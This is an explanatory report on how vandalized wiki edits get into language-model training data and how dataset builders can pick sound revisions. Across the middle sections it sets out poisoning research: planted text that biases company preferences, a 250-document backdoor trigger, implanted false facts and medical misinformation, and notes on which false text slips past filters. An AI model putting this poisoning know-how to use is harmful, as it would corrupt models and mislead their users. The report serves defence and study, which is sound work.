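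The loop can also reach Wikipedia through its sources. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A volunteer can write a sentence about a political crisis by hand and cite such a site accurately. An editor who checks the footnote will find that the source supports the claim, even if a model made the claim up.

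## Does captured text survive data cleaning and change what a model says?

A bad revision in a dump or crawl still has to get through data cleaning before a model trains on it. Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and some of their rules happen to catch the damage that vandals do. Graf and colleagues built HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text gets through. It splits the chance that such text reaches a training set into three parts:

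chance of inclusion = chance of placement × chance of capture × chance of passing the filters

The researchers applied this to public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with their own text. Converting the pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures suggests that a planted comment would survive on about 0.13% of pages, or one in 750.

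This estimate is probably too high. In a separate count of pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. The formula also has no term for spam filters, or for moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

All three parts would differ for an edited wiki page. Anyone can edit an unprotected article, so the chance of placement is close to 100%, but most people can't edit a fully protected one. Capture depends mainly on timing, and a well-timed edit had about a 6.5% chance of being captured in the 2022 dumps.

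The chance that captured text passes the filters depends on whether it came from a crawl or a dump. A crawled article goes through the same filters as any other web page but should do much better than the pages in the comment study. Only 40.4% of those pages passed the English-language filter, for example, while nearly every English Wikipedia article would. Builders who start from a dump often filter it lightly. In the first version of Dolma, from 2023, the main filter for wiki pages removed those with 25 words or fewer. A false sentence that gets into a dump is therefore very likely to stay in the training set.

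Comparing 0.13% with 6.5% exaggerates the advantage of a wiki, because the lower figure includes pages without comments. On a page with comments, a planted comment has about a 4% chance of inclusion (71.9% × 5.5%), as long as nobody deletes it first.

### What the cleaning steps remove

The table shows what the usual cleaning steps would do to three kinds of bad revision. Only the two-thirds figure in the last row comes from an experiment, and the other entries follow from how the steps work.

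| Step | Blanked page | Obscene insertion | Fluent false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Finds almost no text | Keeps words, drops pictures | Keeps it |
| Length and repetition rules | Remove the page | Remove the page if the insertion is long and repetitive | Keep it |
| Language and quality classifiers | Have nothing to judge | Remove the page if abuse fills much of it | Keep it |
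| List of banned words, if used | No effect | Removes the whole article | Keeps it |
| Deduplication | Has nothing to compare | Often keeps it | Often keeps it |
| Rewriting by a language model | Has nothing to rewrite | Probably drops or softens it | Keeps the claim about two thirds of the time |

Comments are at the edge of a page, which helps explain why text extraction removed more than a quarter of them. A sentence in the middle of an article is much more likely to survive extraction.

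The next rules remove documents that are too short, are too repetitive or contain too many symbols. They would remove the invented crisis page as it stood at 14:12, when someone had deleted all the text. The dataset would then have no article on the crisis, but it would not have a false one. If a vandal deletes only half of a long article, the rest usually passes.

Language and quality classifiers score the document as a whole. In one test, Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, and the page scored almost 300 times the quality filter's threshold, which varies by topic. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The rest of the page probably affects the result more than the comment does. Developers often train quality classifiers to favour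 text that resembles Wikipedia, so one false sentence in a real Wikipedia article is unlikely to make them reject it.

Banned-word filters can remove accurate text and miss false claims. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) notes that C4's filters discard any document with obscene words. A vandal who added one listed word to an accurate article just before the crawl could therefore have removed the whole article from that corpus. The same filter would miss a false claim that police had arrested the prime minister, because the claim contains no listed word.

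Deduplication removes repeated text. Revisions 501 and 504 of the invented page differ by one sentence, so a program that looks for exact copies would keep both. A program that also removes near-copies would keep only one of them, usually with no rule for preferring the accurate version.

Deduplicating smaller pieces of text can make things worse. C4 keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once. If its crawl had contained both revisions, this rule could have removed the shared sentences from revision 504 but kept the false claim, because it occurs only once.

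Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this rewriting, using GPT-4o-mini and at least 250 documents for each kind of planted text. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, but fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. A rewritten claim may be harder to trace because its wording no longer matches the original page.

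### Training models on planted text

Researchers have tested the effect of planted text by adding known amounts of it to training data. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). For each of three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, put 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing.

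They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score 50%, and the models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that turns a raw model into an assistant. The instruction tuning data contained no planted text. The token counts are calculated from the size of each model's training set.

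| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

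Before tuning, the effect follows the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the data. The largest model changed about as much with 0.01% planted text as the smallest did with 0.1%, and its training data contained twice as many planted tokens. A larger training set therefore diluted the planted text less than the percentages suggest.

Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions per pair, an increase of two or three points may be noise.

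Most of these examples looked like chat transcripts, with user and assistant labels. Without the labels, the planted text had no effect on the largest model after tuning (−0.3 points). Wiki articles also lack these labels, so this result is the closest to an ordinary wiki edit.

In other experiments, researchers plant a trigger, a rare string of characters that sets off a chosen behaviour whenever it appears in a prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

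The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues put them straight into the training set, so 250 is the number that must survive cleaning. At HalfLife's rate of 0.13%, someone would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get that many through. Pages of gibberish would get through much less often than average, and wiki patrollers would quickly revert them.

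A planted trigger can still work after further training, though sometimes less well. In a second experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that triggers planted early still worked after instruction tuning on clean data, and worked better in larger models.

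Medical falsehoods are closer to what a wiki vandal might write. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors but did as well as clean models on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the damage.

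Even this small share was far more text than one bad edit would add. For the larger of the study's two model sizes, 0.001% of the data would be about a million tokens, or 1,700 articles of the average length the researchers generated. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classes Wikipedia as a "stable" source because its volunteers moderate it heavily, but says a well-timed edit could still get into a dump.

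### Teaching a model one false fact

Most experiments on single facts take a finished model and train it further. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model typically began to accept an invented fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it (1 to 5 million tokens), and that less plausible facts needed more documents.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions. After 500 statements per country, the two small models tested still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

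The false answers had less effect when another task depended on them. The researchers built a game in which a fixed program chooses a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. With models that had seen 1,000 false statements, the program picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games. Asking a model for a fact directly can therefore greatly overstate how often the error will affect other tasks.

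In another test, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133.

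The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson" still produced false claims of arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly produced no such claims. A slanted phrase on a wiki page could therefore mislead a model even if every figure on the page is right.

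Removing a false statement from later training data wasn't enough to undo its effect. When Tian and Rizoiu trained the poisoned models further on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers giving the false capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the right answers to direct questions, but in one version of the experiment the models then did no better than chance at the game. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88% after the same extra training.

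This matters for wiki text because a revert usually just deletes a false sentence. The 15:52 revision of the invented page doesn't mention an arrest, so it contains no correction for a model that learned about the arrest from an earlier copy. A later article saying that the prime minister was at home that afternoon should work better.

The misinformation in these experiments was far more concentrated than it would be in ordinary training data. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the extra training text, over a thousand times the share of medical misinformation in the study by Alber and colleagues.

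### Why the amounts differ

Planting the trigger took 420,000 tokens, while planting the single false fact took 1 to 5 million. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, preferences began to shift with less text than the trigger needed, and more than half of that shift remained after tuning. The studies used different models and kinds of training, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The difference probably depends largely on how much the rest of the training data contradicts the planted text.

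If a trigger string appears only in the planted documents, every example of it teaches the same behaviour, however much clean text is added. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested this by training a model on 1,500 examples of bad behaviour. Without a trigger, 19% to 25% of the model's responses were bad, and adding 30,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 3% to 6%, about the original level. When a particular prompt served as the trigger, the model trained with the same ordinary examples still gave bad responses 49% to 54% of the time after that prompt, and 3% to 5% of the time without it.

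Text that favors one company over another faces only weak competition from other training text, because most articles about Boeing or Airbus don't say which is better. A model therefore starts near 50%, and a little one-sided text can shift its preference. The effect grows gradually, without a sudden threshold. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, which probably explains why the preference fades while a trigger can survive.

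Thousands of pages correctly name the capital of France, in many different wordings, so a false claim about it would have to be repeated many times to change what a model says. A false claim about an obscure village or a minor official would need much less repetition, because few pages state the correct fact. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions about a fact much more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. If only one document covers a subject, a model may learn it poorly, but whatever it learns will come from that document.

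A false sentence of 30 tokens, repeated three or four times during training, adds about 100 tokens. That is roughly 1/250 of the smallest amount in the study by Graf and colleagues, and that amount moved a small model by three points. One captured sentence about a famous politician is therefore very unlikely to change a model's answers. A hoax article about something obscure, copied by other websites, is a more realistic danger. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the largest current models may learn from fewer examples.

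### Which version of a page does a model learn?

The competing text may include other copies of the same page. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well different models predicted the text of each version. A model should best predict the version closest to what it trained on, so the month it predicts best shows how recent its Wikipedia knowledge is.

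For models trained on the Pile, that month was March 2020, the date of the corpus's Wikipedia dump. The builders had included the dump three times, so it outweighed the older copies. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the best match moved to an earlier date because removing the repeated text had given the older copies more weight.

RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, included a Wikipedia dump from March of that year, but over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, and the model trained on the corpus was best at predicting text from mid-2019. A developer could truthfully describe the Wikipedia data as current to March 2023 even though the model mostly learned from versions almost four years older.

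RefinedWeb, a corpus used to train the Falcon models, excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found near-copies of Wikipedia articles in it from other websites. Some copies differed from one another only in small details such as citation numbers. The corpora studied are all older, and developers may have improved their deduplication since.

Having several versions of a page in a corpus can help against vandalism because a short-lived edit will appear in few of them. How much this helps depends on the kind of edit. Suppose a corpus has ten copies of an article about an earthquake, and one says 400 people died instead of 40. The other nine directly contradict it, so the model will probably learn 40.

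If one of ten copies of the invented page says that police arrested the prime minister, the other nine don't mention an arrest, so they don't contradict the claim. An invented addition may therefore face less competition from conflicting text than an altered number does, though nobody appears to have tested this with wiki revisions.

The extra copies make outdated statements a bigger problem. After a long-serving leader is replaced, most versions of a page will name that leader, and only the newest will name the successor. A model trained with equal weight on each copy may learn that the former leader is still in office, even though every copy was accurate at the time.

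### Products that repeated vandalism

Search engines and voice assistants have repeated vandalized wiki text. On 31 May 2018, days before California's primary election, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed "Nazism" among its ideologies. Google told Engadget that its systems usually catch vandalism before it affects search results but had missed this case (*Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology*, 2018). The company removed the label after Vice News asked about it.

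It is unclear which edit Google copied. Poynter (2018) reported that someone added the word at about 7:40 UTC on 31 May and that it was gone within a minute, which suggested that Google had copied the page during that minute. But the Associated Press (2018) found that users had added the word twice that week, and that the first addition stayed for almost a week. A copy made at a random time would be thousands of times more likely to include the first addition than the one that lasted under a minute.

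The Wikimedia Foundation said the vandalism wasn't visible in the article's text. It may have been in a link, which can display one phrase and lead to a page with a different name. A program that reads the article's underlying data would pick up the hidden name, but one that extracts only the visible text for a language model would probably miss it.

On Thanksgiving 2018, Apple's voice assistant Siri showed a picture of a penis when people asked about Donald Trump. According to The Independent's *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image*, someone had put the picture on Trump's Wikipedia page. A Wikipedia administrator said in iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia* that three accounts kept adding it for about two hours while other editors reverted them. Siri's answer changed back and forth with the page. A text-only training set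 would not have included the picture.

Both products took their information from Wikipedia without training a model on it, so the mistakes disappeared once the products received a corrected version. There appears to be no documented case of a language model learning a false claim from a short-lived wiki edit.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that captured vandalism hasn't changed a model's answers. To prove a case, a researcher would need to find the bad revision in the model's training data and show that the claim didn't appear anywhere else in it. Outsiders can do this only for models whose training data is public. Searching a model's answers for the vandal's exact words could also miss a case if the details had changed, as in the bushfire answers, which kept the story of the arrests but changed the number.

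## How can a dataset builder pick a sound revision instead of the latest one?

Most cleaning steps check only a page's text, so a fluent false sentence passes them. The page's edit history provides other evidence, such as how long the sentence stayed up and whether someone removed it. Revision-aware filtering uses that history to decide which revision of a page, if any, enters a dataset.

### The procedure

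A basic version has seven steps.

1. Load the page's history, with the number, time, author and fingerprint of each revision.
2. Find the reverts, which are revisions whose fingerprint matches that of an earlier one.
3. Mark the revisions between each matching pair as undone.
4. Apply a hold window, the time a revision must survive or be open to correction.
5. Check the revert-risk scores of recent edits and the page's protection status.
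6. Take the newest revision that passes.
7. If no recent revision passes, use an older one or leave the page out.

Software for the first three steps already exists. Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* includes wikiq, a program that turns a history dump into a table with one row per revision and marks those that editors reverted. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* describes a file of edit records, going back to 2001, with the reverts marked. A builder can choose revisions from such records and then fetch the text of only those revisions, which is much less work than processing the text of all 1.3 billion revisions on English Wikipedia.

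A careless program can mark good revisions as undone when it compares fingerprints. All blank pages have the same fingerprint, so if a vandal blanks a page, an editor restores it and the vandal blanks it again, the program would treat the second blanking as a revert to the first and the restored page between them as undone. The same mistake happens when a vandal puts back a false sentence word for word. A builder can avoid most of these mistakes by excluding blank pages from the matching and ignoring any revert that someone else soon undid.

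The program also needs a limit on how far back it looks for a match. Because wikiq counts this limit in edits, busy pages need a much larger one. Fifteen edits might cover a year on a page about an abbey, but they would cover less than nine minutes of the first two days of the Virginia Tech shooting page, when it got an edit every 34 seconds.

A revision should count as having survived if nobody undid it, however many other edits followed. A rule that required it to stay the newest for a day would reject every revision of a busy news page.

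### Eight revisions under three rules

Suppose the afternoon in the invented example was a Wednesday and the crisis page got three more edits on Thursday. A builder wants the page as it stood at 18:00 on Thursday.

| Revision | Saved at | Content of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | Wed 13:40 | Accurate: the prime minister has offered to resign, and parliament will vote on Thursday |
| 502 | Wed 14:10 | Nothing |
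| 503 | Wed 14:16 | The text of 501 again |
| 504 | Wed 15:31 | The same, plus the false claim of an arrest |
| 505 | Wed 15:52 | The text of 501 again |
| 506 | Thu 17:10 | Accurate: parliament has accepted the resignation |
| 507 | Thu 17:50 | The same, plus a false claim that the prime minister has fled abroad |
| 508 | Thu 18:20 | The text of 506 again |

The three rules pick three different revisions.

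| Rule | Revision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 507 | Up to date, but says that the prime minister has fled |
| Newest that has survived 24 hours | 505 | Contains no false claim, but says that the vote is still to come |
| Latest, with the next day's reverts applied | 506 | Accurate and up to date, but not available until Friday evening |

The second and third rules apply the same test and differ only in whether the builder goes back a day for text that has already passed it or waits a day for newer text to pass. A builder using the 24-hour rule at 18:00 on Friday would also pick 506.

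Waiting for later edits often doesn't delay training. A developer who starts training in December on a dump from 1 October can already check the text against two months of later edits, and doing so doesn't make the text any older. The third rule is therefore the best default, with as long a look ahead as the schedule allows.

On the page about Amish Shah, the Arizona candidate, the slanted rewrite had been up for ten days by 1 October, so the 24-hour rule could have accepted it. A builder who also checked the following week's edits would have seen an administrator restore the earlier wording. But if other parts of the page had changed in the meantime, the restored page would not match any earlier fingerprint, and the builder would have to compare the wording itself.

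None of the rules removes an error that nobody noticed. If revision 506 had given the wrong vote count and no one had corrected it, the third rule would have kept it.

### What does surviving a day prove?

Suppose 5% of edits to a quiet page are bad, and that 10% of the bad edits and 95% of the good ones survive a day. Out of 1,000 edits, 50 are bad and 5 of those survive, along with about 903 of the 950 good ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing the evidence, amounts here to dividing the bad survivors by all survivors:

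P(bad | survived) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.55%

Waiting a day has made the edit about nine times less likely to be bad. The delay helps much less on a disputed page, where editors also undo many good edits and determined people keep restoring bad ones. If 50% of bad edits and 60% of good edits survive, 4.2% of the surviving edits are bad, barely less than the 5% at the start. Waiting would also discard 40% of the good edits.

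| Situation | Bad edits that survive a day | Good edits that survive | Chance that a survivor is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet page | 10% | 95% | 0.55% |
| Disputed page | 50% | 60% | 4.2% |
| Small wiki with few patrollers | 70% | 99% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot text with unsupported citations | 90% | 95% | 4.7% |

These rates are invented, except for the 10%, which comes from the revert times that Carlini and colleagues measured. That figure is too low for bad edits in general because it excludes those that nobody reverted. Waiting helps when bad edits are much less likely to survive than good ones. It barely helps against machine-written text that seems as credible as the text around it.

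The percentages are also per edit, and a news page may get dozens of edits in a day. If a page contains 40 new edits that have each survived a day, and each has a 0.55% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is about 20%.

A one-day hold also removes fewer bad pages from a dataset than the calculation suggests, because most of the damage in a copy comes from edits that last a long time. Suppose 90% of bad edits last 5 minutes and the other 10% last a week. Without a hold, the week-long edits account for nearly all the bad text in copies. A one-day hold stops all the short edits, but a week-long edit still gets in if the builder makes the copy during its last six days. The hold therefore stops 90% of bad edits but removes only about 15% of the bad pages, while a one-week hold would remove them all.

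This is a reason to vary the window by page. For an article about an abbey, a builder can use a window of a month or more, because the facts rarely change and errors may go unnoticed for weeks. A month-old version of an article on a government crisis is nearly useless, so a builder who needs fresh text has to accept a short window and rely on other signals.

### Revert-risk scores

A revert-risk score is available as soon as someone saves an edit, so it can help when waiting isn't practical. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that produces such scores in 47 languages. The model compares a revision with the one before it. Language models score the inserted, removed and changed text and the page title, and a final classifier combines these scores with details about the edit and, in some versions, the editor.

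The researchers trained it on six months of edits from 2022 and tested it on the following week. Given one reverted and one unreverted edit, the best version scored the reverted edit higher 88% of the time. The figure was 84% for ORES, the older service, and 75% for a crude rule that flagged every edit made without an account.

The model is less precise for selecting text than those figures suggest. When Trokhymovych and colleagues set the threshold to catch three quarters of the reverted edits, editors had reverted only 28% of the edits it flagged. If editors revert 70 out of 1,000 edits, a builder using that threshold would flag about 188, including 135 that editors kept. That is acceptable for patrollers, who look at each edit before acting, but a dataset filter would discard those 135 without review.

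A stricter threshold can miss most of the edits that editors revert. In the Wikimedia Foundation's election analysis, editors reverted most of the edits that scored above 0.95, but these made up only 4% of all reverted edits.

An ordinary edit can get a high score. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance of a revert. A filter with a 50% cutoff would have rejected that revision. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't say which version of the model produces its scores, so a builder should test any cutoff on a sample of edits before using it.

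The score also covers only the latest change, not the whole page. If someone had corrected a comma on the invented page at 15:40, that revision would probably have had a very low score but still contained the false claim about an arrest. A builder has to check the score of every recent edit whose text is still on the page.

Trokhymovych and colleagues excluded edits that create a page, so their tests also don't show how well the model works on the first revision of a hoax or of an article about an event that began an hour ago.

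The fairness tests compared how the models treated edits by people with and without accounts. Editors reverted edits by people without accounts 7.9 times as often as edits by registered users. ORES flagged them 20 times as often, and the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often. Without information about the editor, the ratio fell to 3.1, but accuracy also fell from 88% to 84%. A dataset builder who wants to avoid penalizing newcomers could accept the lower accuracy, because the builder doesn't have to decide within seconds and can use later edits to make up for the missing evidence.

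*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a similar model for Wikidata, warns that vandals could use the open code and data to design edits that avoid detection. It also warns of weaker performance in languages with little training data.

### Text persistence and author reputation

Fingerprints find only exact restorations of a whole page. Researchers have also tracked each piece of text from one revision to the next. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (2007), Adler and de Alfaro gave authors a reputation that rose when later editors kept their work and fell when later editors undid it. Adler and de Alfaro measured how much of an author's text and reorganizing survived, so someone who only moved paragraphs could also get credit.

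The method was tested on the whole French and Italian Wikipedias. On French Wikipedia, editors largely undid 5.7% of edits by registered users within the next couple of revisions, compared with 23.9% of edits by authors with low reputations. Low reputation was therefore a warning sign, but about three quarters of these authors' edits did not disappear so quickly. Counting an author's past edits predicted survival almost as well.

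The method became WikiTrust, which Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010) describe in *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*. It judges a revision b by comparing it with an earlier revision a and a later one c:

q(b | a, c) = (d(a, c) − d(b, c)) / d(a, b)

Here d is the distance between two revisions, based on how many words you would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn one into the other. The result is 1 if the later editor kept the whole change and −1 if they undid it completely. On the invented page, revision 505 restores the text of revision 503, so revision 504 gets −1.

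Unlike fingerprints, this score can give partial credit for partial changes. If one editor adds ten words and the next replaces them with ten others, the first edit gets 0.5, because a replacement counts half as much as an insertion.

WikiTrust also scores the text itself. A new sentence starts with a score equal to a small fraction of its author's reputation, and the score rises each time a well-regarded editor changes something else on the page but leaves the sentence alone. No single editor can raise the score indefinitely, so a high score requires several people. In a test on 1,000 English articles with at least 200 revisions each, text in the lower half of the scale had a 33% chance of disappearing in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for text in general. That low-scoring text made up 3.4% of all text but 66% of the text editors deleted.

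The advantage over a plain hold window is that time alone doesn't raise the score, so a false sentence on a page that nobody edits stays suspect for months. The drawback is that true sentences on that page stay suspect too. The score also treats an editor who fixes a comma as having approved the rest of the page, which they may not have read.

Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team, a volunteer group that selects articles for people without internet access, has used WikiTrust to choose revisions. For version 0.7, released in 2010, the team looked for vandalism with a script and manual checks, which caused a long delay. For version 0.8, released in March 2011, a program scored each article's revisions and chose the most trustworthy recent one. The team reports that this "appeared to produce a largely vandalism-free collection", which is encouraging but is an impression rather than a measured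 error rate.

In 2017 the team planned to combine WikiTrust with ORES for later releases. A planned WikiTrust 2.0 would have selected a good recent revision automatically and could have started with pages such as those on election candidates. The original service has since gone offline, but its code is still available. Another tool, wikiq, can calculate how long the words from each revision last.

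### Protection, tags and the breaking-news flag

Wikimedia Enterprise's feeds include extra fields that it calls credibility signals. Its *API Changelog* dates the revert-risk score and several others to May 2024. The signals give a builder some of the context that editors use, though each has a narrow meaning.

| Signal | What it indicates | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Administrators have restricted who can edit the page | The protected text may be one side of a dispute |
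| Maintenance tags | Editors have marked missing citations, bias, unclear passages or old information | English only, and someone has to notice the problem |
| Noindex | A new English article is under 90 days old and no patroller has approved it | Doesn't cover later edits to the article |
| Text visibility | Administrators have hidden the text of a revision, often because it is private or extremely offensive | Rarely applies to ordinary falsehoods |
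| Reference scores | A model's estimate of missing or risky citations | Six languages |

The visibility field is the simplest to use, because a builder has little reason to train on text that administrators have hidden. Protection is a reason to look more closely at a page, not to accept or reject it. Maintenance tags are most useful when tracked over time. If the number of "citation needed" tags rises from 2 to 10 in a week, the page has probably grown faster than editors can check it.

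On wikis with Flagged Revisions, such as the German Wikipedia, a builder can take the last revision that an experienced editor approved. Approval often takes less than a day. But reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism, so approval doesn't show that anyone compared the text with its sources.

The breaking-news flag seems designed for pages like the invented one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigation*, the 2022 specification for a trial version, called for a program that detects a spike in activity around a new article. Once on, the flag would stay on for 24 hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* also describes the first version as a 24-hour signal for new entries, and states the goal of covering all "big unforeseen" news in English.

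If the flag still works like this, it would turn off on the second day of a crisis that might last for weeks. It might also never turn on for the prime minister's biography, because that page has existed for years. So the flag being off doesn't show that a page has settled. A builder can judge this better by using the page's history to compare its edits and reverts over the past week with their usual level.

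Wikimedia Enterprise says the signals are not filters, rankings or judgments of good and bad edits. A dataset builder can still reasonably use them to make a filter, as long as the builder tests it and doesn't treat its output as Wikimedia's verdict on the article.

### What the filter gets wrong

Every rule that rewards text for surviving later edits favours the established version. If a newcomer corrects an old error and a regular editor reverts the correction out of habit, the filter keeps the error. If a large biased group controls an article, the group's text will survive for a long time with the support of several experienced authors, so a system like WikiTrust would give it a high score.

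Newcomers are at a further disadvantage. Adler and colleagues gave new authors almost no reputation because vandals would otherwise open new accounts. This is a sensible defence, but on a news page, a filter that waits for trusted authors could discard much of what one-time contributors reported first.

Small wikis have the opposite problem, because bad edits survive when no one is there to undo them. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' training data, the share of edits reverted ranged from 1% on the Esperanto Wikipedia and 2% on the Urdu one to 27% on the Hindi one. A low share can mean that the edits are good or that few people are checking them, and it's often impossible to tell which from the history alone. For a small wiki, paying a few fluent speakers to read a sample would be more useful than adjusting the hold window.

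The history data also has faults. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate revisions, inconsistent page titles and redirects that are hard to filter out. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Duplicate rows on wmf_content.mediawiki_content_history_v1 after big reconcile* reports that duplicates once stopped an update, a problem the Foundation has since fixed. Two records of the same revision have the same fingerprint, so a program could mistake the second for a revert. Removing records with repeated revision numbers before looking for reverts prevents this.

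Missing revisions are harder to deal with. In early 2026 an engineer found that the Foundation's checks were overlooking pages that administrators had deleted and later restored. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Missing reconciliation for MWCH* describes a test on Italian Wikipedia in which a corrected check found 3,519 revisions of such pages missing from a period of about four months. That is a tiny part of the wiki, but contested pages are probably more likely than others to be deleted and restored. If the missing revision is the revert, the filter will accept the text that the revert removed.

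Wikimedia may also update old records when someone renames an account, moves a page or reverts an edit, so one month's file can differ from the previous month's even for events from ten years ago. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift* notes that this has been investigated very little. Wikimedia keeps only the last two versions of its edit-record files, so a builder who wants others to be able to repeat the selection should save the version they used.

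### Crawled pages with no revision number

A builder can apply the same procedure to a crawled wiki page if they can identify its revision from the revision number in the original HTML or from the crawl time. The crawl time can point to the wrong revision because a website sometimes serves a stored copy that is a few minutes old.

When only plain text is left, the builder can compare it with the revisions from around the likely date and choose the closest. This also works for copies on other websites, but it takes a lot of computing for a page with thousands of revisions. It takes less computing to remove everything that closely resembles a Wikipedia article from the crawl, whichever website it came from, and add the selected revisions separately.

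When a wiki doesn't publish its revision history, a builder can compare the same page across several monthly crawls and look for sentences that appear in only one of them. This would flag the false claim of an arrest, but it would also flag "parliament will vote on Thursday", which was true when someone wrote it, because the comparison can't show why a sentence disappeared.

### What open corpora do

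The Common Pile and FineWiki take the latest revision of each wiki page. But FineWiki and Wikimedia Enterprise's structured dataset on Hugging Face keep the revision numbers, so their users can replace any text that editors have since reverted.

It is less clear how the builders of Dolma 3 chose their wiki revisions. The choice can matter more than Wikipedia's tiny share of such a corpus suggests, because developers may use wiki text again in a second, late stage of training called midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that one midtraining mix for the previous generation of models included 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks four times, and these copies together made up almost 5% of the mix. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the newer models also have a midtraining stage, with 100 billion tokens.

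The offline release of 2011 suggests that revision-aware filtering can produce cleaner articles, but whether it produces a measurably better model is an open question. Any average gain is likely to be small, since few articles contain a bad edit at any moment and one false sentence rarely changes a model's output. The gain should be larger for obscure subjects and small languages, but their edit histories are also the least informative.

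Whether to filter therefore depends mostly on how much work it takes. Keeping the revision number takes almost no effort and lets others check the data later. Applying later reverts is easy once the edit records are available. Calculating reputations for every author takes a lot of work, and without a test on trained models it is hard to say that the extra precision is worth it.

### Timestamps as a defence

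Revision times can also protect a model after training. Most research on data poisoning measures robustness by how many bad examples a model can tolerate. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead measure it by how long an attack lasted and how early it began. An attacker can often add more examples easily, but can't directly change the dates a server recorded for them.

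Their defence trains a separate model on each period's data and lets the models vote. Suppose 24 models each learn from one month of news headlines, and 20 of them classify a new headline as politics and 4 as world news. An attack that lasted six months could affect at most six models. Even if it switched all six votes from politics to world news, politics would still win by 14 votes to 10. The guarantee holds however many false headlines the attacker added in those months.

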